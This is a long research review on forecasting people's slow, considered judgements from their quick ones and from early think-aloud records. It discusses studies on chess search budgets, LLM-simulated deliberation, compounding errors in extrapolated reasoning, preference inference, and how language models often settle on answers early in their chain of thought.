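Researchers have predicted slow judgements from quick ones, but only over a few minutes and with modest success. Evans and colleagues made the most direct attempt in 2018. They asked people the same question at three time limits and trained algorithms to predict the last answer. Others have since modelled how long people search before choosing a move in a game, or used language models to predict how opinions change after a conversation.

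### Fermi comparisons and political claims

Participants in the 2018 study answered two kinds of question. In Fermi comparisons, they used general knowledge and rough arithmetic to judge which of two quantities was larger. For example, they judged whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, and whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. The other questions were about claims by American politicians and journalists that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, such as a claim that Ohio had lost over 100,000 more jobs since the stimulus package passed. Participants could search the web only when answering questions about these claims.

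Participants gave the probability that a statement was true. On Fermi questions, they had 15 seconds for a fast judgement, another 60 to revise it into a medium one, and another 180 for the slow one. For political claims, the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. A slow judgement therefore took at most about four minutes on Fermi questions and eight on political claims, and participants could stop sooner. The judgements that motivated the project were much longer, at five hours.

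More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgements. Most were volunteers who wanted to get better at estimating probabilities. The researchers had tried using paid online workers in a pilot, but struggled to find a way of paying them that rewarded effort without tempting them to look up the Fermi answers.

The algorithms had to predict h(q, u, 2), a person's slow judgement on a question, and their score was the average squared error. For a slow answer of 0.9, a prediction of 0.7 had a squared error of 0.04 and a prediction of 0.5 had a squared error of 0.16. To imitate a project that could collect few slow answers, the researchers hid most of them during training. In the harshest version, the training data included slow answers for only 3 per cent of person-question pairs.

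### How well the algorithms did

One of the two best methods was a regression that pooled everyone's answers to a question and modelled how they changed over time. The table compares it with a neural network and three simple baselines.

| Method | Fermi, all slow answers available | Fermi, most hidden | Politifact, all slow answers available | Politifact, most hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
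| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Predict the true answer | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Predict the usual response to true or false statements | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Taking square roots puts these errors back on the scale the participants used. Always guessing 50 per cent misses by about 37 percentage points. The regression missed by 31 points on Fermi questions with all the slow answers available, and by 34 with most of them hidden. It missed by 35 or 36 on the political claims.

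With most slow answers hidden, the regression kept 60 per cent of its advantage over guessing on Fermi questions and about 70 per cent on the political claims. This mildly supports the idea that quick answers can substitute for slow ones. But the researchers did not report how well the regression would have done with the few remaining slow answers alone, so the quick ones may account for only part of that advantage.

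The last two baselines were based on whether each statement was true. The first predicted that everyone would give the right answer with complete confidence, and did much worse than guessing 50 per cent. Suppose a statement is true and four people's slow answers are 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. Predicting 1 for all of them gives an average squared error of 0.175, mostly because of the person who answered 0.3. Predicting 0.5 gives 0.075, and predicting their average, 0.65, gives about 0.053. The second baseline instead predicted how people typically respond to true statements and to false ones.

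The regression beat even that baseline on Fermi questions when it had all the slow answers, probably because other people's answers reveal which questions are hard or misleading. It did worse than the baseline on the political claims. Evans and colleagues concluded that a language model good enough to work out the truth could improve the predictions. Current language models would probably get most of these questions right, and may have been trained on PolitiFact's verdicts. They could therefore match the second baseline without learning anything about how people deliberate.

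The results also provide less evidence about predicting a person's slow answer from their own quick one than the project's aim suggests. To keep the training and test data apart, the researchers removed each test participant's medium answer to the question, and in 80 per cent of cases their fast answer too. The regression also did not account for who had given each answer. Its errors therefore mostly measure how well other people's answers predict somebody's slow judgement, and there were few such answers, with roughly three people answering the average Fermi question and two the average political claim. The published comparison also omits the obvious baseline of repeating the person's own fast answer. Ought put the data and code online, so someone could still run that test.

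### What the researchers blamed

Evans and colleagues acknowledged that their data had "serious limitations". Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones, but by less than they had hoped. People tended to start near 50 per cent and grow more confident in one direction or the other, while those who were confident from the start seldom changed. Because deliberation changed judgements so little, an algorithm could learn little about it from these data.

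Differences between participants were also hard to distinguish from noise. The researchers had expected some people to be better at science questions and others at sport, which would have let an algorithm learn from similar people, as film recommendation systems do. But half the participants answered five questions or fewer, and the data could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally skilled. Individual differences also had little room to appear because the responses were probabilities, and most slow answers to true statements fell between 60 and 100 per cent.

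Finally, there were fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, too few for the language models of the time to learn which ones people would find difficult. Without that ability, an algorithm cannot predict anything about a question that nobody has answered yet.

The researchers recommended more answers per person, richer responses such as a written review, and harder tasks in which each bit of extra work slightly improves the answer. They had begun a third task along these lines, asking machine learning researchers how useful a paper was for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

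The study recorded only participants' answers, not what they considered or searched for between the fast judgement and the slow one, so the researchers suggested recording those steps next. If a participant moved from 50 to 90 per cent on the claim about Ohio, we can't tell from the data whether she found the employment figures or decided to trust the speaker.

### A search that stops early

Another approach models the thinking itself. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) treat a person as running a search that stops before it is complete. They assume that people in a group want the same thing, such as to win at chess, but differ in how long they search for a way to get it. The length of the search is the inference budget, which is latent because nobody observes it. They infer it from people's choices.

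The usual alternative treats mistakes as noise, assuming that people choose better options more often but with some randomness. In a simple maze, someone who prefers an orange star to a blue one walks to the orange star. The same person settles for the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to find, though not longer. Noise can't explain this change, but a limited search can, because the person may not have looked far enough ahead to find the route. If a system for learning what people want ignored this limit, it might infer that the person had come to prefer the blue star.

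The probability of a move is an average over the possible budgets:

P(move) = Σ P(budget) × P(move | budget)

Suppose a chess player can capture a pawn, and a longer search would show that the capture loses a knight. For simplicity, assume she has only two search budgets, and that she captures 80 per cent of the time with the short one and 20 per cent with the long one. If her earlier moves suggest that she uses the short budget 70 per cent of the time, the model's probability of a capture is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If she does capture, the probability that she used the short budget on this move rises from 70 to about 90 per cent (0.56 / 0.62).

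We can predict what she would do with more time by raising the budget and keeping everything else the same. If she always used the long budget, the model predicts that she would capture only 20 per cent of the time. It therefore predicts a specific change of mind from choices she made quickly.

The method requires a search that can stop at any point and return its best answer so far. One long run then also gives the predictions for every shorter run, which keeps the calculation manageable.

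Jacob and colleagues first tested their method on artificial maze-walkers that looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The model inferred almost perfectly how far the walkers looked ahead, and it predicted 44 per cent of their next steps, compared with 20 per cent for a model with noise. But the researchers had generated those steps with the same kind of search that the model assumed, so the result shows only that the method works when its assumptions are true.

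With human chess players, the gain was small. A program that learned to copy players without searching predicted 42.06 per cent of their moves. Adding a fixed amount of search raised that to 43.64 per cent, and inferring a separate amount for each rating band raised it to 44.17 per cent. An alternative model that instead adjusted how much players in each band relied on their first impressions reached 43.77 per cent.

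The inferred budgets varied sensibly. They were larger for stronger players, for those facing stronger opponents, and in games with longer time limits, as one would expect if the budget reflects thinking time. However, Jacob and colleagues fitted a separate budget for each time limit. They did not test extrapolation by raising a budget inferred from someone's fast games and checking whether it predicted the same person's moves in slow games. That test would have required an estimate of how much extra search a player does in an extra minute of thought.

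Larger budgets for stronger players are harder to interpret. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues also reported that expertise increases planning depth, the number of moves ahead a player considers. But strong players may also be better at choosing which moves to examine, so a model that describes people only by how much they search could overestimate how long strong players search.

Someone who has longer to think about an unfamiliar game might imagine more ways it could go instead of following each one further. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) compares models of how people play and judge games they have just learned. A version that looked three moves ahead fitted people slightly worse than one that looked a single move ahead, though the difference largely disappeared towards the end of a game.

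Outside games, it may be unclear what the search would be. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) notes that people who have to wait before applying a rule follow its wording more closely, but that this doesn't necessarily mean they are working through a series of inferences. If they aren't, a longer wait might make no further difference, even if a model with a bigger budget predicts one.

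### Changing the clock

Some newer chess models learn the effect of time directly from clock data. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained a model to imitate online players using 1.8 billion positions. The model receives the board, the players' ratings, the game's time limits, the time each player has left and the speed of their recent moves. For comparison, they trained a second version without the timing information.

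They then looked at positions in which players had less than 5 per cent of their starting time left. The players blundered in 11.6 per cent of these positions, and the model, given the real clock times, blundered in 11.4 per cent. When the researchers kept the boards the same but changed the timing information to show plenty of time left, the model's rate fell to 9.0 per cent.

This predicts what people would have done with more time to think, but Dziwniel and Lu did not check it against players who actually had more time. The model learned from ordinary games, in which players who run short of time may differ from equally rated players who don't. They may have been struggling with the position for several moves, or they may play worse under pressure. Some of the drop from 11.4 to 9.0 per cent could therefore reflect these differences rather than the effect of time. A better test would give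 the model the positions from an experiment like the one by Medvegy and colleagues, in which the same players chose after 15 seconds and again after several minutes.

The model also predicts how long people will think, with an average error of 2.3 seconds, against 3.5 for the version without the clock. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) presents Allie, a program that also predicts thinking time and uses the prediction to decide how much to search. Dziwniel and Lu report that players found Allie took too long to move when there was only one reasonable option. Predictions of thinking time could help a researcher pick out the quick judgements that people would want to revisit.

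### Opinions after discussion

Researchers can't predict political opinions by searching through legal moves, so they have turned to language models. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tried to reproduce a deliberative poll that South Korea held in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. They created 498 simulated citizens from survey records, giving each a respondent's age, sex, province, occupation and party. The simulated citizens read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The researchers repeated the simulation with six language models.

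| Stage | Real panel in favour of resuming | Simulated citizens in favour, across six models |
|---|---|---|
| Before any information | 57.0% | 29–89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34–63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31–49% |

The percentages leave out people who chose neither side. All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel favoured resuming it. Predicting no change from the first survey would have missed the final result by about 2 points, while the closest model missed by 10. Telling each simulated citizen the respondent's real first answer reduced the error, mostly because the models then stuck to that answer, but the best of those runs still missed by more than 5 points.

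Support for sending more offenders to prison fell by 19 points at the 1994 poll on crime, so a forecast of no change would have failed badly there. A single poll with a stable result is therefore a limited test. The simulated debates were also less extensive than the real three-day event, which had experts and moderators. Because the organisers did not release individual answers from the later surveys, Jang and colleagues could compare only totals. Many people on the real panel may have switched sides in opposite directions, leaving the totals little changed.

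Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used data from 100 online groups who had discussed a logic puzzle about which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Shao gave each simulated participant one real person's answer from before the discussion, then let the simulated group talk. In the 45 groups where every real participant had spoken, 51 per cent of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the simulated groups with a language model in its chat mode and 96 per cent in its reasoning mode.

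The simulated groups often agreed without finding the solution. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, such as "maple" and "lantern", 74 per cent of the groups in reasoning mode agreed on a wrong answer. A forecaster using these simulations would greatly underestimate how often people still disagree after talking.

Other researchers have asked language models to predict a real person's change of mind from what the person read or said. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used an online forum where people post an opinion, invite challenges, and mark the replies that change their view. Eight language models judged whether a reply had changed the poster's view. Half of the replies had, so random guessing would be wrong 50 per cent of the time. The models were wrong 41 to 46 per cent of the time, and the highest kappa, a measure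 of agreement beyond chance, was 0.178. Posters responded better to replies that brought in new material, while the models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Some unmarked replies may have gone unread, which would make the models look worse than they are.

Predictions were better when the models could see a whole conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people rated a belief from 0 to 100, discussed a related question with a chatbot, and rated the belief again. Four language models were given the conversation and the first rating, and predicted the second. The correlations between predicted and actual changes ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. But the typical error was 20 to 22 points, compared with about 22 from predicting the average change for everyone. Adding information about people's backgrounds and personalities did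 not consistently help.

Having real people deliberate briefly may be easier than simulating them. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans discuss policy proposals with a chatbot for about ten minutes. The proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls, and average opinions tended to shift in the same direction as in those polls. People assigned to talk to a chatbot about travel showed no such pattern. So a short conversation might help predict how a much longer event would change public opinion.

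The deliberative polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together on average, but the chatbot conversations did not. The conversations and the polls also had different participants, so the study can't show whether someone who changed their mind in ten minutes would hold the same view after a weekend of discussion.

### Adding the reasoning

No published study appears to have tested whether a record of someone's early reasoning improves predictions of that person's slower judgement. Shen and colleagues come close, because their models read what people said before the second rating. But they did not run a version without the conversation, so their results can't show how much it added. The record also covers all the thinking up to the final answer, and may include people saying that they have changed their mind. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links transcripts of small-group discussions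 to changes in opinion, but it does so for whole groups, and it also uses transcripts of the discussion itself rather than a record of early reasoning.

The 2018 design would need only a few additions. Participants could think aloud during the fast judgement, stop, and then give a slow judgement much later. The same language model would predict the slow judgement under three conditions: from the question and the fast answer alone, with the person's own recording added, and with a recording of someone else who gave the same fast answer added instead. The third condition matters because any recording contains facts and arguments about the question, which could help the model even if they revealed nothing about this person. Some participants should also give both judgements in silence, in case thinking aloud changes the later answer.

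Researchers could collect and code the early recordings fairly cheaply, using methods like those of Wurgaft and colleagues. The slow judgements would still be expensive, and if they took a week, the researchers would also need to record what people read and whom they talked to that week.

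## When can a short record show where longer thought would lead?

To carry a person's reasoning past the point where the person stopped, a machine has to learn a pattern from the early thoughts and continue it. Let q be the problem and s₁, s₂ and so on the person's thoughts in order. A learner studies many records and fits a rule, p, which gives the probability of each possible next thought from the problem and the thoughts so far. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of a whole line of thought ending in a judgement y. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, write the reasoning of language models in much the same way:

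P(s₁, …, sₙ, y | q) = p(s₁ | q) × p(s₂ | q, s₁) × … × p(y | q, s₁, …, sₙ)

Suppose the person stopped after k thoughts. The learner starts from those k thoughts, draws the next one from the rule, adds it to the record, and repeats these steps until it reaches a judgement. A thousand such runs give a distribution of judgements, which is the learner's forecast of h(q, u, T), the person's judgement after the longer time T.

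The multiplication works for any sequence, so it requires no assumptions about people. The risky assumption is that a rule fitted to the first k thoughts also describes the later ones. The forecast is trustworthy only if five conditions hold.

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Speaking did not change the rule | A player sticks to a plan because she has said it aloud |
| The record contains what the next step depends on | She is working backwards from a ten but never mentions it |
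| The reports are true | A house-hunter credits the schools, but chose the last home she saw |
| Later steps follow the same rule | A person starts checking only after the recording ends |
| The model stays close to human reasoning over a longer run | Small differences add up |

The record can have three problems, which vary by task. Talking can change the thinking, although plain thinking aloud often changes it little. People also leave out practised steps and sometimes invent reasons. Even a perfect record would leave the last two conditions in doubt.

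These conditions apply to forecasts made by continuing the person's thinking. A forecaster who predicts that people won't change their minds needs no record of their thoughts.

### Two people with the same first minute

The figures in this example are invented. Ana and Ben each answer the same 100 questions. For every question, their transcripts for the first minute are identical, complete and true, and after that minute each of them has 40 answers wrong. Both then spend another hour on the questions. Ana checks her answers and catches 70 per cent of her errors, without spoiling any answer that was right:

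0.40 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.12

She ends with 12 per cent of her answers wrong. Ben spends the hour thinking of more support for what he has already said, and still has 40 per cent wrong at the end.

A learner with only these first-minute transcripts must make the same forecast for both. If it predicts the midpoint, 26 per cent, it is off by 14 percentage points each time. Recording a million more first minutes would not help, because they would show only what people do in the first minute.

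Ana may not have changed her way of thinking when the minute was up. She may always test an answer once she has one, and the recordings may have stopped just as she reached her answers. In that case her rule stayed the same, but the learner had no recordings of her testing an answer.

One remedy is to record both people on easier questions, which they can answer and check within a minute. The researcher then has to assume that someone who checks a sum will also check an opinion about a tram line. Another remedy is to collect some hour-long records. Records of other people would show how common checking is, but not whether Ana does it. Records of Ana working on other questions would be better evidence, but the short records were supposed to avoid the expense of collecting long ones.

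Real transcripts are never identical, and early doubts are some sign that a person will reconsider. Only an experiment can show how well those doubts predict the person's answer an hour later.

### Fifty steps at 98 per cent

Suppose now that the rule stays the same and the learner has nearly got it right. At each step, its next thought agrees with the person's 98 per cent of the time. Again the figures are only an illustration. If departures are independent, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely, the chance of a 50-step run without any departure is:

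0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a learner matches the person on 98 per cent of steps, and departures are independent, only about 36 per cent of 50-step runs will match the person at every step. Fifty steps may cover only a few minutes of talk. Over 500 steps, about one run in 24,000 would match throughout. For 90 per cent of 50-step runs to do so, the learner would need to match the person on about 99.8 per cent of steps.

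Departures are unlikely to be independent. A model that went wrong on a fifth of the steps in one run out of ten, and never in the other nine, would agree on 98 per cent of steps overall, and 90 per cent of its runs would be free of departures. But one odd thought may also lead to more mistakes by putting the model in a situation that no human record covers.

Many differences between the model's reasoning and the person's don't affect the conclusion. The model may think about rents before traffic when the person would have done the reverse, and still reach the same view. It may also make a slip that a later step corrects. The person wouldn't repeat her own thoughts word for word if she started again, so a sensible test compares the conclusions that the runs reach.

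In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested how often an error in one reasoning step leads a small language model, Gemma-2-9B, to a wrong answer. They took questions the model had answered correctly in several steps, inserted an error into one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. On school mathematics problems, the error led to a wrong answer only 3.9 per cent of the time, because the model usually carried on as if the error weren't there. The figure was 22.3 per cent for multiple-choice knowledge questions and 40.9 per cent for a set of hard reasoning problems.

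The errors were altered numbers in the mathematics and false statements elsewhere, so Jia and Mu also tested the missing combinations. False statements in the school mathematics problems led to a wrong answer 6.5 per cent of the time, while altered numbers in harder arithmetic did so 64.5 per cent of the time. Task difficulty therefore mattered much more than the kind of error.

If a fraction f of departures change the final judgement, the chance that a 50-step run contains none of those departures is (1 − 0.02f)⁵⁰. The table uses the three rates from the main experiment.

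| Share of departures that change the judgement | Runs in which none does |
|---|---|
| 100% | 36% |
| 40.9% | 66% |
| 22.3% | 80% |
| 3.9% | 96% |

These rates come from blatant errors in a model's reasoning, and a model imitating a person would usually depart from that person's thinking in subtler ways. They also come from questions with right answers, which a line of thought can return to after an error. A person deciding whether she prefers quiet streets or quick journeys has no right answer to return to. The questions that take people five hours probably belong nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

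A model's departures from a person's thinking are worse when they all lean the same way than when they are random. The simulated chemistry students described earlier were too fluent and too coherent. A model with that fault might resolve a doubt at every step where a person would have kept doubting, and reach a confident judgement that the person would never have reached.

### Goals and errors

To predict whether someone will change their mind, we often have to decide which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Suppose a woman chooses a home beside a busy road. If she forgot about the noise, she may change her mind after another day's thought, but if she isn't bothered by noise, she probably won't.

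Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. Together these produce the person's policy π, meaning what they would do in every situation:

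p(R) = π

An observer sees a person's behaviour (π) and tries to infer her goals (R) and her planner (p), the process that turns goals into actions. For any R, some p would produce exactly the observed behaviour. For example, a chess player who usually plays well but sometimes loses her queen may want to win and make occasional mistakes. She may want nothing and play these moves out of habit. She may want to make exactly the moves she makes, including losing her queen, in which case she never errs. Or she may want to lose but be so bad at choosing losing moves that she usually plays well.

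Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last three accounts, though most people would reject them as contrived. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Reversing both the player's goal and her planning adds only a few instructions, so the account in which she wants to lose is about as simple as the one in which she wants to win. The accounts in which she acts from habit or wants whatever she does are among the simplest.

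The sensible account is probably longer, because it has to specify every human bias and its strength. The argument for this is not a proof, and all the comparisons assume a reasonable programming language. But the reversed goal alone shows that simplicity can't identify what someone wants.

Slow judgements can still be predictable despite this result, which assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, including what the woman would choose after a week. Anyone who knew that could forecast her slow judgement without deciding what she wants. A short record doesn't show what she would choose after a week, and a forecaster who fills that gap by imagining her with fewer errors must first decide what counts as an error.

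Traces help with this, up to a point. If the woman says "Oh no, I forgot about the road", few people would doubt that she made a mistake. But speaking is also behaviour, so the remark might be an excuse, and a sufficiently contrived planner can produce the words as easily as the choice. To use the remark, the learner needs an assumption such as "people who say they forgot something usually did". Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because they concern what counts as reasonable and no amount of observation can supply them. They infer that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational.

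Given an assumption of that kind, a think-aloud record can help distinguish between explanations that fit a person's choices equally well. The woman's choice of home is consistent with both forgetting the noise and not minding it, but her remark fits one of these explanations much better. Her later judgment of her own reasoning deserves less weight. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument, so her judgment may depend on when someone asks for it.

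The limited-search models in the previous section assume a particular planner, which lets Jacob and colleagues infer goals and thinking time together. In their maze test, where the walkers were built to plan that way, they attribute the model's wrong predictions to poor estimates of how much each exit was worth to the walkers. Some of the errors must also come from the randomness built into the walkers' choices. Even so, goals seem to have been harder to infer than thinking time.

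### What more reasoning does for a model

Any current version of these proposals would use a language model as the learner, and developers can easily make a model reason for longer. The 2026 results suggest that longer model reasoning is a poor substitute for giving a person more time.

In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on 30 management decisions. Each decision came in a neutral version and one designed to trigger one of six biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Reasoning models were no less biased than similar models that answered directly, and their bias did not reliably shrink as they reasoned for longer. All seven models showed anchoring, but when a choice was reworded as a gain or a loss, they tended to shift in the opposite direction from people. A model may therefore not start with the biases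 of the person it is imitating.

The study covers only a narrow range of reasoning lengths. One model used about 118 tokens (words or parts of words) whether its limit was 1,024 or 8,192, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 on any item. The study tested each bias with only five items, and developers have since released stronger models. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) examined a wider range of token limits and found that extra reasoning can eventually reduce accuracy, at a point that differs between models.

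A model's answer also tends to stop changing well before the model stops writing. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models after each sentence and made them answer. A small model, Qwen3-4B, changed its answer at some point on only 32 per cent of questions. After its last change, it wrote 760 more tokens on average.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, studied only cases in which reasoning had clearly made a difference to the answer. Even in these cases, three models settled on an answer around the middle of their reasoning on average, and one of them, gemma-4-26B, often did so within the first quarter. The later sentences often expressed doubt or rechecked the answer, but had little effect on it. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, kept its answer 95 per cent of the time when the researchers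 altered a fifth of the numbers in the text after the point where it had settled, and 61 per cent of the time when they altered a fifth of the numbers before that point.

How early a model settles on an answer also depends on the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to read a model's eventual answer from its internal activity. On questions that mostly required recall, the program could often read the answer near the start, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, the internal answer developed much more in step with the written reasoning. Sudden realisations and changes of direction in the text occurred almost entirely in responses where the internal answer also shifted a good deal, so at least some of them seem to reflect real changes in the model's answer.

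Some decisions come even earlier. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, before a model had written any reasoning, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes tell whether it would use a software tool. By altering the model's internal activity, they reversed 7 to 79 per cent of these decisions, depending on the model and the test. The reasoning that followed often justified the new decision, much as people defended a photograph they had not chosen.

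Later reasoning may be useful even when it does not change the answer, because it may be a check that found no errors. When Scalena and colleagues altered half of the later numbers instead of a fifth, 28 per cent of the answers changed, so the later text had some influence. However, *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that steps near the end had little influence on the answer, and in one case interfered with it.

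A correct final answer is also not good evidence that the reasoning behind it was sound. Liu and colleagues measured whether each step in a model's reasoning relied on the earlier steps that logically support it, and whether the model relied mainly on steps that lead to the answer. Both measures were only weakly or inconsistently linked to getting the answer right. They also differ from brevity, since short reasoning can still rely heavily on steps that don't lead to the answer.

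A model used to extrapolate a week of someone's thinking might settle on an answer at the start and then generate fifty pages of apparent reflection. The output would look just like that of a person who had thought hard and kept her view. Researchers could detect this by interrupting the simulation at the same points at which they interrupt people. If people change their chess move about half the time and the simulated players hardly ever do, the extra pages do not represent extra thought.

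### Where reflection leads

The argument so far depends on the assumption that longer thought leads to a single conclusion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions this in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). He examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever they would value after ideal reflection, for instance with full information and unlimited time. He had been inclined to accept this view himself.

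He worries that people who learn the same things in a different order may end up with different values. He imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. Should her ideal reflection include reading it? She would call the book brainwashing before reading it and an insight afterwards. On the view in question, her values are whatever the reflection produces, so no further fact about value could show which description is right.

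She could try to settle the matter by asking how she would like to reflect, but she may be torn about that too. Asking which method her ideal self would choose is circular, because the method determines who her ideal self is. Christiano's definition of considered judgement has a similar problem, since several conflicting sets of answers might satisfy it.

A defender can reply that nobody has to specify the whole process in advance. A person can take small steps she already trusts, such as sleeping on the question, getting the facts and dealing with whatever is urgent, and then, slightly wiser, choose the next step. Different routes may also converge, and where they don't, they may still rule out the same options. Carlsmith agrees that small steps are reasonable, and he doubts that many of his possible ideal selves would devote themselves to eating bricks. But he concludes, "You have to actively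 create yourself", because he thinks some choices along the way will express no value the person already has.

The defender's reply works best for the first few steps. After that, the person may approve of each step even though the steps add up to a change they would have refused at the start. The reader of the novel is glad afterwards that she read it, but that doesn't show that reading it was wise.

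Someone who only wants to predict a judgement can treat this as ordinary uncertainty. Suppose the woman thinking about the tram line would oppose it if she read the shopkeepers' letters before the traffic figures, and support it if she read the letters afterwards. The right forecast is then a probability for each answer, and a record of her first minute could improve it only if it also showed what she would read first. A system meant to act on her considered view has a harder problem, because it would have to pick one of her possible conclusions. It could act when the different orders lead to the same answer, and ask her when they don't.

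### From one minute to one hour

The experiment proposed in the previous section would show whether early reasoning improves a forecast. A larger version could also show which of the five conditions fails. Its questions should include long estimates with a checkable answer, policy choices, and conflicts between values. Each question would come with a fixed set of facts, and participants could not search the web or talk to anyone, so that only their thinking time varied.

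Every participant would give a judgement and a confidence rating after one minute. They would learn only afterwards whether they had been randomly assigned to answer again immediately, after ten minutes or after an hour. If they knew sooner, they might pace themselves, and the first minutes would not be comparable across groups. The group that answers again immediately would show how much answers vary without further thought.

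The study would also randomly assign participants to stay silent throughout, think aloud for the first minute only, or think aloud the whole time. With the three time limits, this makes nine groups. The study would need about 390 people per group, or roughly 3,500 in total if each person answers one question, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 50 and 60 per cent in how many people change their answer.

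A language model would then forecast the hour-long judgements for people and questions that were not in its training data. As in the smaller experiment, it would be given each person's first answer with that person's recording, a stranger's recording or no recording, but here it would also be given the person's confidence rating. The researchers would train one version on first-minute records only, and another on hour-long records as well. They would compare both with a forecast that nobody changes their mind. The researchers should fix the scoring in advance and report results separately for people who changed their minds, since the forecast of no change is bound to do well on everyone else.

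| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The silent and first-minute groups reach different judgements | Talking changed the thinking, so the forecast does not apply to silent thought |
| A person's own recording helps no more than a stranger's | The first minute reveals little about where this person is heading |
| The recording helps only after training on hour-long records | Short records are useful, but cannot replace long ones |
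| The recording helps even after training on first minutes alone | Extrapolation works over this range |

Records from the group that talks for the whole hour would show where a failure begins. Researchers could test how well the first-minute rule predicts the next thought at minute 2, minute 10 and minute 50, starting each time from the person's real thoughts up to then. If accuracy falls over the hour, later thinking follows a different rule or depends on things that people did not say. If accuracy holds steady but the model still drifts from the person's thinking when it continues from its own output, the drift comes from errors that build up with each predicted thought.

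To measure how much the order of arguments affects final judgements, half of the people given an hour could read the arguments in favour first and the other half the arguments against. Any difference between the two groups' final judgements would limit how accurate a forecast from the first minute could be.

Going from one minute to one hour is a sixtyfold extension, as is going from five minutes to five hours, Ought's estimate of the time needed for a single careful judgement. If the recordings didn't help over an hour, there would be little reason to pay for the longer study. The longer study would still be necessary if they did help, because people who work for five hours take breaks, forget things and come back with new ideas, which happens little in a one-hour session.
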